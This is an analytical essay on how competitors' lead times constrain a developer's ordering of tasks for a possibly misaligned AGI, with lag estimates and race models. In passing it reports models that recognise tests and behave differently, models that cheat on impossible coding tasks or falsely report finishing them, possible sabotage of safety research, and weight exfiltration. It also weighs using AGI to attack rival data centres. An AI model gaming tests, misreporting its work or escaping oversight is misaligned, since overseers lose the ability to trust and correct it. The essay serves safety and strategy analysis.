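# How competitors' deployment limits the time for a careful ordering of AGI tasks

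## What is being put in order, and why do rivals matter?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled humans. The boundary is vague, and companies draw it differently. OpenAI's charter, quoted in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026), defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

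A developer with AGI could use it on almost any problem and must choose where to start. Demand would decide this for an ordinary product, but the developer of an AGI may not know what the system is really aiming at, and some mistakes could be enormous and permanent. A cautious developer would therefore start with tasks that are fairly safe and easy to check, and leave the dangerous ones until it understands the system better. This takes time, and meanwhile other developers, some perhaps less careful, are building comparable systems.

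### Why use a system that may be misaligned?

A system is misaligned when its goals conflict with its developers' intentions. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this can happen. Developers may reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers. The system may also learn the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. Nobody could have spotted this by watching the training, because an agent seeking the coin and one seeking the place behave identically until the coin moves.

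Testing before use does not settle the question either, because capable models can often recognise a test and behave differently in it. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) report in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that standard alignment evaluations recently failed to distinguish production models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists tests that models cannot distinguish from real settings among the things still to be invented. Until such tests exist, an advanced system is best described as "possibly misaligned", meaning that it may behave well but its developers cannot rule out that it pursues aims they did not intend.

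Developers use such systems anyway. According to Pistillo and colleagues, by November 2026 Claude, Anthropic's AI model, was writing more than 90% of the code the company merged, while Anthropic's staff read about 50 of the roughly 100,000 transcripts that automated monitors flagged each week. Competition explains part of this. Once AI does most of the work, every step that waits for a human delays the rest, and a company that keeps those steps falls behind one that drops them.

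Another reason, unrelated to profit, is that making AGI safe may take more work than humans can do in the time available, so the system may have to help. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *AI for AI safety* (2025), argues that if AI labour speeds up the development of more capable AI while safety work still depends on scarce human researchers, capabilities will probably advance faster than safety. He hopes for a "sweet spot", a range of capability in which AI systems can radically improve safety but, given the precautions around them, cannot yet overpower humanity. He is not confident that this range exists, or that anyone would stay in it for long.

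A post on Anthropic's alignment blog proposes a similar trade-off: surround a model with half a dozen or so independent safeguards, called bumpers, and correct course whenever one catches a problem. Its author concedes that this largely gives up on "highly-confident, principled arguments for safety", and that reusing the same tests will gradually select for models that pass them. He still considers it the best available option if progress stays as fast as he expects.

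According to Carlsmith, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-standing AI safety organisation, thought as of early 2024 that humanity should find ways to enhance human intelligence before attempting technical alignment. On that view, no ordering of tasks makes a possibly misaligned AGI safe to use. Debating which task to do first assumes that at least some uses are worth their risk.

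### Four candidate tasks

That presupposition is easier to defend when the developer gives the system a bounded job instead of broad discretion. *Task AGI open problems* contrasts an AGI that carries out limited tasks with a "sovereign", which acts on its own judgement in all areas. A task has an end, the system can stop to ask its users what they meant, and it needs only as much power as the job requires.

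Suppose one company has a possibly misaligned AGI and its staff have proposed four jobs for it. The system could do safety research on how to align its successors. It could secure the company's computers to stop outsiders from stealing the model and the model from copying itself elsewhere. It could design ways to verify a treaty limiting AI development, such as chips that reveal when someone uses them for a large training run. Or it could act against rival projects, for example by breaking into their data centres and disabling them. Carlsmith includes a version of each in his catalogue of uses and singles out direct military enforcement as one of the scariest.

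The four uses carry different risks, even if the same model does them all. Bengio and colleagues point to three features of a system's setting: how critical the surrounding systems are, what resources and channels the AI can reach, and what it has permission to do. Unlike a customer-service chatbot, an agent with access to cloud computing can create new computing resources or smuggle out model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Designing a treaty's verification needs little more than documents and a place to write. Attacking rivals needs network access, offensive tools and standing permission to use them, which is roughly what a misaligned system would seek for its own purposes.

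Some uses also lower the risk of later ones. Carlsmith describes a safety feedback loop in which AI labour that is safe to use today improves the methods for building safe systems, judging how risky a system is and holding back development when necessary. Those improvements make it safe to use stronger AI tomorrow. If the company secures its computers in the first month, the other three tasks run on better-defended machines, which they would not if it left security until last.

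A developer can also build trust in a system through work that humans can check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. Crisp tasks, such as writing a mathematical proof or the code for an experiment, produce work that experts can verify and reliably agree on. Deciding what an experiment implies about a system's alignment is fuzzy, and human judgement on such questions can repeatedly err in the same direction. It seems sensible to start with crisp tasks, watch how the system performs, and give it more responsibility as its record grows.

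The record supports only limited conclusions, though. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported having finished such a task in 29% of samples. Those failures are still fairly easy to catch. Good conduct is harder to interpret, because a misaligned system that understands its position has strong reason to behave well while the stakes are low and humans are checking. A long run of correct proofs is decent evidence that the next proof will be correct, but much weaker evidence of how the system would behave with access to a rival's data centre.

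A rough comparison of the four jobs looks like this:

| Task | Risk in the task itself | Effect on later tasks | Can humans check the result? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety research | Moderate: the system could sabotage the methods that will shape its successors | Potentially the largest | Code and experiments, yes; conclusions about alignment, often not |
| Securing the company's computers | Moderate: the work needs deep access | Makes theft and escape harder | Mostly, though a hidden back door is hard to find |
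| Designing treaty verification | Low: the output is a design | May give everyone more time | Largely, and rivals have their own reasons to look |
| Acting against rival projects | High: offensive tools, possible retaliation | May remove a threat or start a conflict | Often only afterwards |

People can reasonably disagree about whether safety research should come before or after security, because safety research could help later tasks the most, but its most important parts are the hardest to check. Hardly anyone with unlimited time would start with the attack on rivals.

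### The deployment problem

Developers have limited time. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, described the dilemma this creates as the "deployment problem". A company on the verge of extremely powerful AI could cause a global catastrophe by building and using it too quickly, but if it moves too slowly, someone less cautious may deploy a dangerous system first. He called these dangers action risk and inaction risk, and compared the dilemma to a race through a minefield where one mine could endanger all the racers.

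Karnofsky's argument assumes that such AI could arrive fairly soon, that it might well be misaligned, and that it could be hard to tell whether it is. The third premise matters a lot because if everyone could see that a system was dangerous, even a reckless company would have a selfish reason to leave it switched off. When the evidence is ambiguous and the profits are large, some companies will convince themselves that their own system is fine. Karnofsky warned that cautious companies are prone to this too, since anyone can come to believe that their systems are safer than their competitors' and that they should go first.

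He did not conclude that careful developers should stay out, because the least careful would then end up with the strongest systems. He hoped that cautious companies and governments would together stay powerful enough to contain the others, by stopping a dangerous deployment or limiting the damage from it, and that safe AI would help them do so. He found the prospect unnerving even on the optimistic assumption that safe systems would take only about 10% more effort than dangerous ones, because there might still be many developers, and any of them could skip the extra effort.

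The extra effort is what turns competition into a safety problem. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) asserts flatly that AGI built without regard for safety is faster and easier to develop than AGI that is safe, so that those who ignore safety may arrive first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts the trade-off into a model of two states racing to deploy AGI. In the model the probability that the AGI is aligned, π, depends on the time τ that a state spends on safety research before deployment. With no research π is close to zero, with unlimited research it approaches one, and each further month adds less than the month before. A simple curve with this shape is

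π(τ) = 1 − e^(−λτ),

where λ is the rate at which research produces safety. Take λ = 0.5 per year, a value chosen purely for illustration. Ten years of research then give a 99% chance of alignment, and ten weeks give about 9%.

The model optimistically assumes that enough time eventually solves the problem. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research lacks the safe trial and error that other sciences use to correct their mistakes, so a wrong conclusion may survive until someone acts on it. But the model's pessimistic result for short periods doesn't depend on that assumption, since doubting that ten years is enough gives no reason to expect more from ten weeks.

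A rival's speed also depends partly on the developer's own behavior, and a developer that hurries out of fear may create the competition it fears. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing raises the risk for the racer as well and makes opponents more likely to race. It disputes the usual case for racing, which treats the situation as a prisoner's dilemma in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. This is a good argument against starting a race, but it is less useful to a company whose rival is already close and shows no sign of stopping.

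### Lead, window and outside risk

How cautious a developer can be depends on a few quantities that are easy to confuse. One is the developer's lead, the time a rival needs to reach the front-runner's current capability. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models competitors under an agreement to hold back, explains the basic value of a lead, which is that it leaves time to respond while a follower catches up.

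The window is the time between a system's becoming useful for important tasks and the moment when a rival's deployment makes the disadvantages of further caution too great. Its length is usually related to the lead but need not equal it. If a rival is six months behind and will spend another month testing before it deploys, the front-runner's window is about seven months. If the rival is careful, its arrival may not close the window at all. If the rival steals the front-runner's weights, the lead shrinks to almost nothing almost immediately and the window may disappear too, which is another reason to secure the computers early.

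Outside risk is catastrophic risk from other actors or events rather than from the developer's own system. Examples include a rival's misaligned AGI, an engineered pandemic, and a war between major powers. Outside risk makes waiting dangerous, so another month of checking is worthwhile only if it removes more danger than outside risk adds during that month.

With a ten-year window, the company in the example can proceed roughly as the table suggests. It spends the first year on its own security, giving the system access to one part of the network at a time and having people inspect the changes. Safety research runs alongside, slowly enough for outside scientists to repeat the important experiments. Engineers in several countries try to break the system's designs for verifying a treaty, and governments have years to negotiate and install the equipment. By the time anyone has to decide whether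 to act against a rival, the company knows far more about its AGI, and the treaty may have made that decision unnecessary.

Ten weeks are about a fiftieth of that, and the tasks in the plan can't all be shortened in proportion. The year of security work becomes one week, which is enough to fix the worst vulnerabilities and remove unnecessary access but not to rebuild a network. AI can run experiments faster, but the scientists who are supposed to repeat them still need months. The verification scheme is affected most, because even if the AGI finished an excellent design in a few days, factories would still have to make the chips and governments would have to sign a treaty. A treaty that took effect in the third year would be too late to stop a rival from deploying in the eleventh week.

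Of the four tasks, only the attack on rival projects could change the rival's timetable in the time available. The ten-year plan put it last because it was the most dangerous and needed the most groundwork, and after ten weeks almost none of that groundwork exists. The developer can keep to the plan and reach its deadline with the first tasks half done and the rival unaffected, or it can skip to the attack and give its most dangerous task to a system it has barely begun to understand.

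## How much time does a leading developer have?

Public measurements from 2025 and 2026 put the leading AI companies much nearer to the ten-week case than the ten-year one. Most estimates of their lead fall between seven weeks and eight months. The estimates differ partly because they compare the leaders with different rivals, and partly because "ahead" can mean several things.

A lead is measured in calendar time. The gap in capability is how much better the front-runner's system is today, and the length of the lead doesn't determine its size. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, June 2026), a blog post, compared open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones, which customers can reach only through the developer. On an index of hard tests, the open-weight model GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51, the same as an OpenAI model from 3.4 months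 earlier. By then Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 60. Z.ai was 3.4 months behind OpenAI's old position, but it won't necessarily gain the remaining nine points in another 3.4 months.

Safety depends most on how much of its lead the developer will give up. A company that is six months ahead may keep two months in reserve in case it has misjudged its rival, and its investors may insist that it still be three months ahead when it finishes. That leaves one month for safety work. Benchmarks can't measure this number because the company chooses it, and it may choose differently once a rival's launch is in the news.

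### How close are the rivals?

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and records which model had the highest score at each point. GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024 and was the first of 17 models to take the lead between then and June 2026. These 17 models led for a median of about seven weeks, and none led for as long as 100 days.

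Epoch's figure of seven weeks is for individual models, so it is a poor estimate of a company's lead. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days and OpenAI's o1 then led for another 98, so the company stayed ahead for more than six months. Epoch also counts a change of leader whenever the top score rises, even if the increase is within the margin of error, so some of the short leads may have been ties.

Developers of open-weight models are further behind. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch AI found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average lag was four months, up from three in an earlier study that ran from 2023 to October 2025. The lag is six months if the open model must score higher than the closed model it is catching. A third estimate uses the gap in capability, which averaged 8 ECI points.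 Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points equal about seven months of progress.

These differences arise because the frontier moves in jumps, and a follower's score usually falls between those of two of the leader's models. Matching the follower to the older model overstates the lag, and matching it to the newer one understates it. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth line through the scores, but concedes that this can hide a sudden break in the trend.

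A general score may also be the wrong measure if the danger lies in one particular skill. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. It did worse at attacking whole simulated networks. On one of these attacks, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. UK AISI gives the network attacks less weight because it has fewer of them. Its internal tests in 2025 had mostly put the lag at 6 to 10 months, so open models seemed to be catching up. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of 6–7 months for GLM-5.3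 in October 2026, but Epoch used its own cyber index, so the gap may not have widened again.

Estimates for China are similar, which is expected because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. Epoch AI found that from 2023 to late 2025, the best Chinese model was on average seven months behind the best American one, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates models for the US government, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in the spring of 2026. In July, its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put the best Chinese model CAISI had tested six months behind overall and four months behind in cyber.

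A leading developer therefore probably has one or two competitors a few weeks or months behind it and a larger group about half a year behind. How much time it has depends on which of them would deploy without much care.

### What release dates hide

All these figures compare release dates, and a company may have a model for months before it releases it. Suppose the leader keeps a finished model in-house for h₁ months and the follower keeps a comparable one for h₂ months. Then

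true lead = measured lag + h₁ − h₂.

If the measured lag between two releases is four months, but the leader tested its model for three months before release and the follower released at once, the true lead was seven months. If the leader released at once and the follower waited three months, the true lead was one month. Epoch notes that the leading closed companies do not always release their most capable models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, so the published lags probably understate their lead over open models. Between two closed companies, the published lag could overstate or understate the lead.

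Public benchmarks can also mislead, because developers can tune a model to tests they have seen. *How far behind are open models?* compares public and private tests and concludes that the public ones understate open models' lag by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference may be an artefact, because some testers run open models through outside providers that degrade their performance.

Past lags may also be of little use for predicting the next one. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that UK AISI had seen. AISI warned that its four-month figure does not predict how soon open models will match these jumps.

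A rival that has matched the leading developer's model and finished its tests still needs enough chips to run its own model on many tasks at once. That model may also perform worse in the real world than in the laboratory. UK AISI's simulated networks, for example, had no active defenders. These obstacles give the leading developer more time, but much less if a rival publishes its model's weights, because anyone with suitable hardware can then start using the model immediately.

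### How followers catch up

A follower's main handicap is usually a lack of computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. Companies with so little must either use each chip more efficiently or find a shortcut.

Some poorer companies do excellent research of their own. DeepSeek came close to OpenAI on some benchmarks with a fraction of the training compute. But Epoch doubts that poorer companies can keep out-inventing richer ones. Testing ideas takes a lot of compute, some ideas help more at larger scale, and rich companies can outbid the others for talent. OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers about twice what DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for purchasing power. A rival of similar size is more likely to catch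 up through its own research, and the turnover at the top of Epoch's index is decent evidence that this happens.

Copying a method takes fewer resources than discovering it, because followers already know that it works. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several companies followed o1, the first reasoning model, within months. But even a follower that learned every detail on the day of release would have to train its own model, which might take three months, and the leader would keep advancing in the meantime. A follower that stole the methods would face the same delay.

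Methods also spread when staff change employers. *High Stakes for Nations in the Great AI Race* describes how companies recruit rivals' key staff for their knowledge of the "secret sauce", and judges this a slow and costly way for knowledge to spread. Knowledge can also move towards the leaders. Researchers have left OpenAI for Mistral, a smaller French company, but many others have left universities for the richest laboratories.

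Training on a leader's outputs, loosely called distillation, favours the follower much more clearly. The follower puts many questions to the leader's model and trains its own model on the answers, so it gets the results of expensive research for the price of the queries. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Epoch estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens (fragments of words), and about 4 billion are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, an earlier reasoning model. A smaller model that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs scored 94% on a set of mathematics problems, against 97% for R1, and 62% on graduate-level science questions, against 72%. The smallest distilled models fell much further behind R1. Epoch's guess, which it admits is weak, is that distillation has the same effect as multiplying a follower's computing power several times, which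 would narrow a tenfold disadvantage but not close it.

A leader can prevent competitors from distilling its best model by keeping the model from the public, but it then loses the revenue a release would bring. It can also ask for legal protection. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (2026) reports that US companies want Washington to regulate distillation. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, which gives an investor's view, predicts that enforcement would make distillation slower and more expensive but would not stop state-backed followers.

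A state can help in other ways too, above all with money and chips. Epoch sees signs in China's latest Five-Year Plan of a stronger push towards AGI, and Chinese companies can get round export controls by smuggling chips or renting them through the cloud. But it thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because Chinese chip production is behind and hard to expand quickly, and it is much less sure about the years after that. If this is right, a state programme is a bigger threat to a ten-year window than to a ten-week one.

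Theft of weights could end either, because the thief skips research and training. CAISI got a working copy of GLM-5.2 by downloading its weights and putting them on rented servers. A thief with the weights of a closed model would likewise need only suitable chips and the software to run it. The measured lags don't show how often this happens, because a thief has good reason not to submit the model to a public benchmark.

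Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can remove the safeguards and pass on copies that nobody monitors, and the developer cannot take the model back. Epoch reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes that were published but not yet shipped to users into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each. The leading developer faces this problem however secretive it is, because if the second-place company publishes its weights, everyone further behind gets that company's model.

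Except for independent research, these channels mostly help a follower catch up with the leader and do little to help it move ahead. That difference matters a lot to shareholders but is less comforting to a cautious leader, because a rival can end the leader's time for careful ordering without overtaking it, just by reaching the level at which careless deployment becomes dangerous.

### What faster research does to a lead

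So far, a month of work has produced roughly the same amount of progress from one year to the next. This will change if AI takes over much of the research. If a follower is three months behind the leader at today's speed, and its research suddenly runs ten times faster, it will reach the leader's present position in about nine days (91 ÷ 10).

If only the leader has the speed-up, the gap after t months is

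G(t) = 3 + (10 − 1)t.

After one month the leader is 12 months of ordinary progress ahead, and after three months it is 30 ahead. It goes on pulling away until its own research slows down. A lot therefore depends on who gets the speed-up and when:

| Who does research ten times faster | Gap after three months, in ordinary progress | Calendar time the follower then needs to reach the leader's position |
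| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 3 months | 3 months |
| Both companies, from the same day | 3 months | About 9 days |
| Only the leader | 30 months | 30 months |
| Each company, once its own AI is good enough | 30 months | 3 months |

If the speed-up comes from a company's own AI, the bottom row is probably the most realistic. The follower's AI becomes good enough three months after the leader's did, and the follower then progresses at the same pace as the leader. The leader is now two and a half years ahead in capability, but because it is still only three months ahead on the calendar, it has no more time for caution than before.

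Slowing down doesn't create extra time either, but it does spread the lead over a longer period. If the leader stops when its AI first becomes good enough, the follower catches up after three months. If the leader continues at half the new speed, the follower catches up after six months, because 10(t − 3) = 5t when t = 6. By then both companies' systems are 30 months of ordinary progress past the starting point, and they may need far more safety work than the one the leader started with.

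A calendar lead could still grow if the leader's advantage in chips lets it run more AI researchers than the follower can. Epoch expects this effect to become important within a few years and to widen the gap even if the difference in computing power stays the same. A leader that keeps its best system in-house also prevents followers from training their models on its outputs. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* suggests that the American lead may already be growing for this reason, and Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief executive, has said that the gap may be "actually widening".

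There are good reasons to doubt that the process would run very far. AI companies spend most of their computing power on experiments, and a researcher who thinks ten times faster still has to wait for the experiments to finish. Followers can also use AI in their research, including models the leader has released. Each improvement may also be harder to find than the last, which would slow the leader and give followers time to copy its work.

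The data do not yet show a lead compounding much. Epoch's index has risen in a nearly straight line since September 2024, and UK AISI found that the lag in cyber skills had shrunk since 2025. But these measurements cover only released models, so they would not show a leader pulling away in private until it published something. The case for a compounding lead therefore depends more on arguments about chips and secrecy than on the measurements so far.

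### Can a developer tell how far ahead it is?

Experts can disagree by half a year about how far a model trails the frontier, even when they can test it. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to publish, for example, DeepSeek V4 Pro looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but DeepSeek's own technical paper put it 3 to 6 months behind the frontier. CAISI, which had fixed its list of tests before it saw any results, estimated eight months. V4 Pro nearly matched Claude Opus 4.6 on a public set of graduate-level science questions (90% against 91%) but scored lower on a test that CAISI had kept private, in which the model rewrites programs in another language (44% against 60%).

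The release of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, caused similar confusion in July 2026. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that the model tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the text ranking of Arena, a website where users vote on models' answers. Within days the British and American institutes had tested its ability to carry out cyberattacks, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it significantly below the newest frontier models. Both results may be accurate. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the weak cyber results. A leading developer that looked only at the ranking would have concluded that its lead was gone.

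The leading developer can correct this kind of mistake by privately testing a rival's model once it is released. Before then, it has to guess from the rival's chip purchases, hiring and leaks. Chip purchases are probably the best clue because they limit what the rival could have trained, but they would not reveal a stolen model or a new method that needs much less computing.

Suppose a developer is eight months ahead but believes it is only two months ahead. On the illustrative curve from the first section, where research produces safety at a rate of 0.5 per year, two months of work give an 8% chance of alignment and eight months give 28%. The developer gives up most of the safety it could have had because it fears a rival that is not close. *Against racing to AGI* warns that such hurry may also provoke rivals to race. The developer will then take their speed as proof that it was right to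 worry.

Overestimating the available time is also dangerous. If a developer plans for eight months but has only two, a rival will deploy when the plan is a quarter finished. It is hard to say which error is worse in general, but only underestimating leaves a chance to correct the mistake later. If a developer expects a rival within two months and none appears, it can return to the careful plan, provided that it has not already used the system for something irreversible.

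## How does a deadline change the best order of tasks?

A developer usually has to choose its plan before it knows when a rival will deploy. How much this uncertainty should change the order of tasks depends on a few probabilities. The small model below, made for this text with invented numbers, illustrates how they interact.

### A quick plan and a careful plan

Suppose a developer wants to use a possibly misaligned AGI for a protective act, which will end the danger from careless rivals if it works. The most drastic example is a decisive act, a single large use of AGI to stop others from causing a catastrophe. If a rival deploys before the developer finishes the act, a catastrophe follows with probability q. The rival deploys at a constant rate r per month, so the chance that it has not deployed after t months is e^(−rt), and the average wait is 1/r months.

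The quick plan is to act at once. This takes one month and has a 20% risk of causing a catastrophe. The careful plan starts with six months of safety work, which has a 1% risk of its own and cuts the act's risk to 5%. The total risks are

quick risk = (1 − e^(−r))q + 0.20e^(−r)

careful risk = 0.01 + 0.99[(1 − e^(−7r))q + 0.05e^(−7r)].

In both formulas, the term with q covers cases where the rival deploys first, and the term after it covers cases where the developer finishes. The careful plan gives the rival seven months to deploy first instead of one.

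| Rival's average wait | Quick, q = 40% | Careful, q = 40% | Quick, q = 20% | Careful, q = 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 months | 20.3% | 9.8% | 20.0% | 7.6% |
| 12 months | 21.6% | 21.3% | 20.0% | 12.5% |
| 6 months | 23.1% | 29.8% | 20.0% | 16.2% |

If q is 40%, the careful plan carries half the risk of the quick plan when the rival is five years away on average. The two plans are about equally risky at 12 months, and the quick plan is clearly safer at six months. A shorter deadline favours the quick plan almost entirely by raising the careful plan's risk. The quick plan's risk hardly changes from row to row, because a rival has only one month in which to interrupt it.

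With q at 20%, the careful plan is better in every row, and it is worse only if the average wait is under about 2.4 months. A developer that never acts faces a risk of q, since the rival eventually deploys, so at 20% the quick act is exactly as dangerous as doing nothing. Acting quickly therefore makes sense only if the rival is more dangerous than the developer's own quick act. Relying on that comparison is uncomfortable because the developer estimates both risks itself and, as Karnofsky warned, companies easily come to believe that their own systems are safer.

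A fixed date would make the choice clearer. If the developer knew the rival would deploy in exactly eight months, the careful plan would have a risk of about 6%. If the date were six months away and q were 40%, the same plan would have a risk of about 41%, because the developer would spend all six months preparing for an act it would not have time to perform.

### How much caution is worth the wait?

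The developer can also do some of the safety work and then act. Let a be the risk of the act if the developer performed it now. Another month of safety work is worthwhile if it lowers a by more than roughly

r(q − a),

which is the chance that the rival deploys in that month times the extra risk if it does. With an average wait of six months and q at 40%, this comes to 3.3 percentage points for the first month. The careful plan removes 15 points in six months, or 2.5 a month on average, so if progress is steady the developer should not even start.

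Safety work may achieve most at the beginning, though. Suppose the act's risk falls by the same proportion every month, at a rate k, and still goes from 20% to 5% in six months. Ignoring the small risk of the safety work itself, the developer should stop and act when

a = rq/(r + k).

It should then do about three weeks of safety work if the average wait is six months, almost three months if the wait is 12 months, and almost nine months if the wait is 60 months. A tighter deadline shortens the safety work, but only a much tighter one eliminates it, and the work that reduces risk fastest should come first.

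*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) makes a similar comparison for humanity as a whole. Its author guesses that superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research lowers this by about one percentage point. Natural disasters such as asteroid strikes add only about 0.0001 points a year, so they are no reason to hurry. Other dangerous technologies, such as synthetic biology, are a better reason to hurry. A careless AGI rival can add far more risk than natural disasters do. If q is 40% and the average wait is 12 months, it adds about 3.3 points a month.

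### Buying time first

So far the developer has only been able to accept the deadline. Now add a time-buying task, a use of AI whose main purpose is to lengthen the window. It takes one month, has a 2% risk, and cuts the rate at which the rival arrives to a quarter. If the developer does this first and then follows the careful plan, the total risk is

0.02 + 0.98{0.01 + 0.99[(1 − e^(−2.75r))q + 0.05e^(−2.75r)]}.

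The 2.75 is one month at the full rate plus seven months at a quarter of that rate. With q at 40% and an average wait of six months, the risk is 20.3%, compared with 23.1% for the quick plan and 29.8% for the careful plan alone.

The order of the tasks matters a great deal. If the developer does the safety work first, then buys time and then acts, the same three tasks have a total risk of 31.6%, because the chance of the rival arriving stays at its full rate for seven months. Buying time should come early because it protects every later task, but the developer also has to use the time it gains. If the developer buys time and then carries out the quick act anyway, the risk is 25.3%, which is worse than acting at once.

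Modest changes to the assumptions reverse this result. Time-buying is worse than the quick plan if it only halves the rival's rate (25.7%), if it takes three months (26.4%), or if its own risk is above about 5%. It is also worse if the average wait is under about four months, even if the other numbers keep their original values. A time-buying task should come first only if it is quick, fairly safe and quite effective, and it is far from obvious that any real task is all three.

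### What if the rival reacts?

In this simplified model, the rival does not react to the developer, the tasks run one after another, the risks are independent, and the developer knows every number. Leaving out the rival's reaction is probably the most serious simplification. If the developer's caution persuaded a rival with an average wait of six months to halve its pace, the careful plan's risk would drop from 29.8% to 21.3%, making it better than the hasty plan. Haste could also make the rival speed up.

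*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI, where each team's caution depends on the others'. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so a team can make up for weak research by skipping precautions. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. When μ is large, skill affects who wins more than skipping precautions does.

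A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care which team wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own safety level.

Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to an equally safe rival is worth es, so the team gains εes/μ. But it would have won anyway in one case out of n, and there it now runs an extra risk of ε, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance at

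s = μ/(en),

or at full safety if this is more than 1. If teams know only their own capability x, they choose s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1, so the weaker teams take more risk.

If all capabilities are public, only the top two teams matter. To win, the second team must set its safety level more than the capability gap Δ below the leader's level s, for a payoff of at most s − Δ. Letting the leader win gives the second team a payoff of s(1 − e). The leader can therefore raise its safety level to Δ/e before the second team gains by competing, and this limit is close to zero when the gap is.

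The formulas give these chances of disaster when μ = 2:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More enmity makes a disaster more likely in every case except when there are two teams and neither knows any team's capability, including its own. Those teams take full precautions at either level of enmity. More teams make a disaster more likely in all the cases shown, but the effect can reverse when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five, because only weak teams skimp on precautions and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than one.

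More surprisingly, Armstrong and colleagues find that the race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, although when enmity and μ are low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capabilities than for each to know only its own. This seems to count against testing rivals' models, as described in the previous section. But each team in their model chooses its level of safety only once, so a leader can't see a rival slow down and then slow down too.

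Later work is more favourable to openness. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) cites research by Emery-Xu and others in which publishing capabilities reduces risk, except in highly rivalrous races where cutting corners practically guarantees victory. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any time while a safety threshold rises steadily. Both firms risk a common disaster whenever the leading firm's capability is above the threshold. Of racing and pacing, only racing can last if the danger is low, only pacing can last if it is high, and either can last in between.

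Pacing in their model is much like a developer spending its lead, which means slowing down for safety and letting rivals catch up. The follower always races, while the leader advances to a chosen distance above the threshold and then pauses until either safety or the follower catches up. The leader pauses out of self-interest, since a disaster would end its profits too. Hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain, because a firm that secretly breaks away can build a larger lead before its rival responds. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) similarly finds that if monitoring is so noisy that news of a stop travels too slowly for the other firm to reciprocate, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops.

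This favours openness when rivals can see each other's progress and have time to respond. A developer with ten weeks may lack both that visibility and the time to respond, and the older, more pessimistic result is then harder to dismiss.

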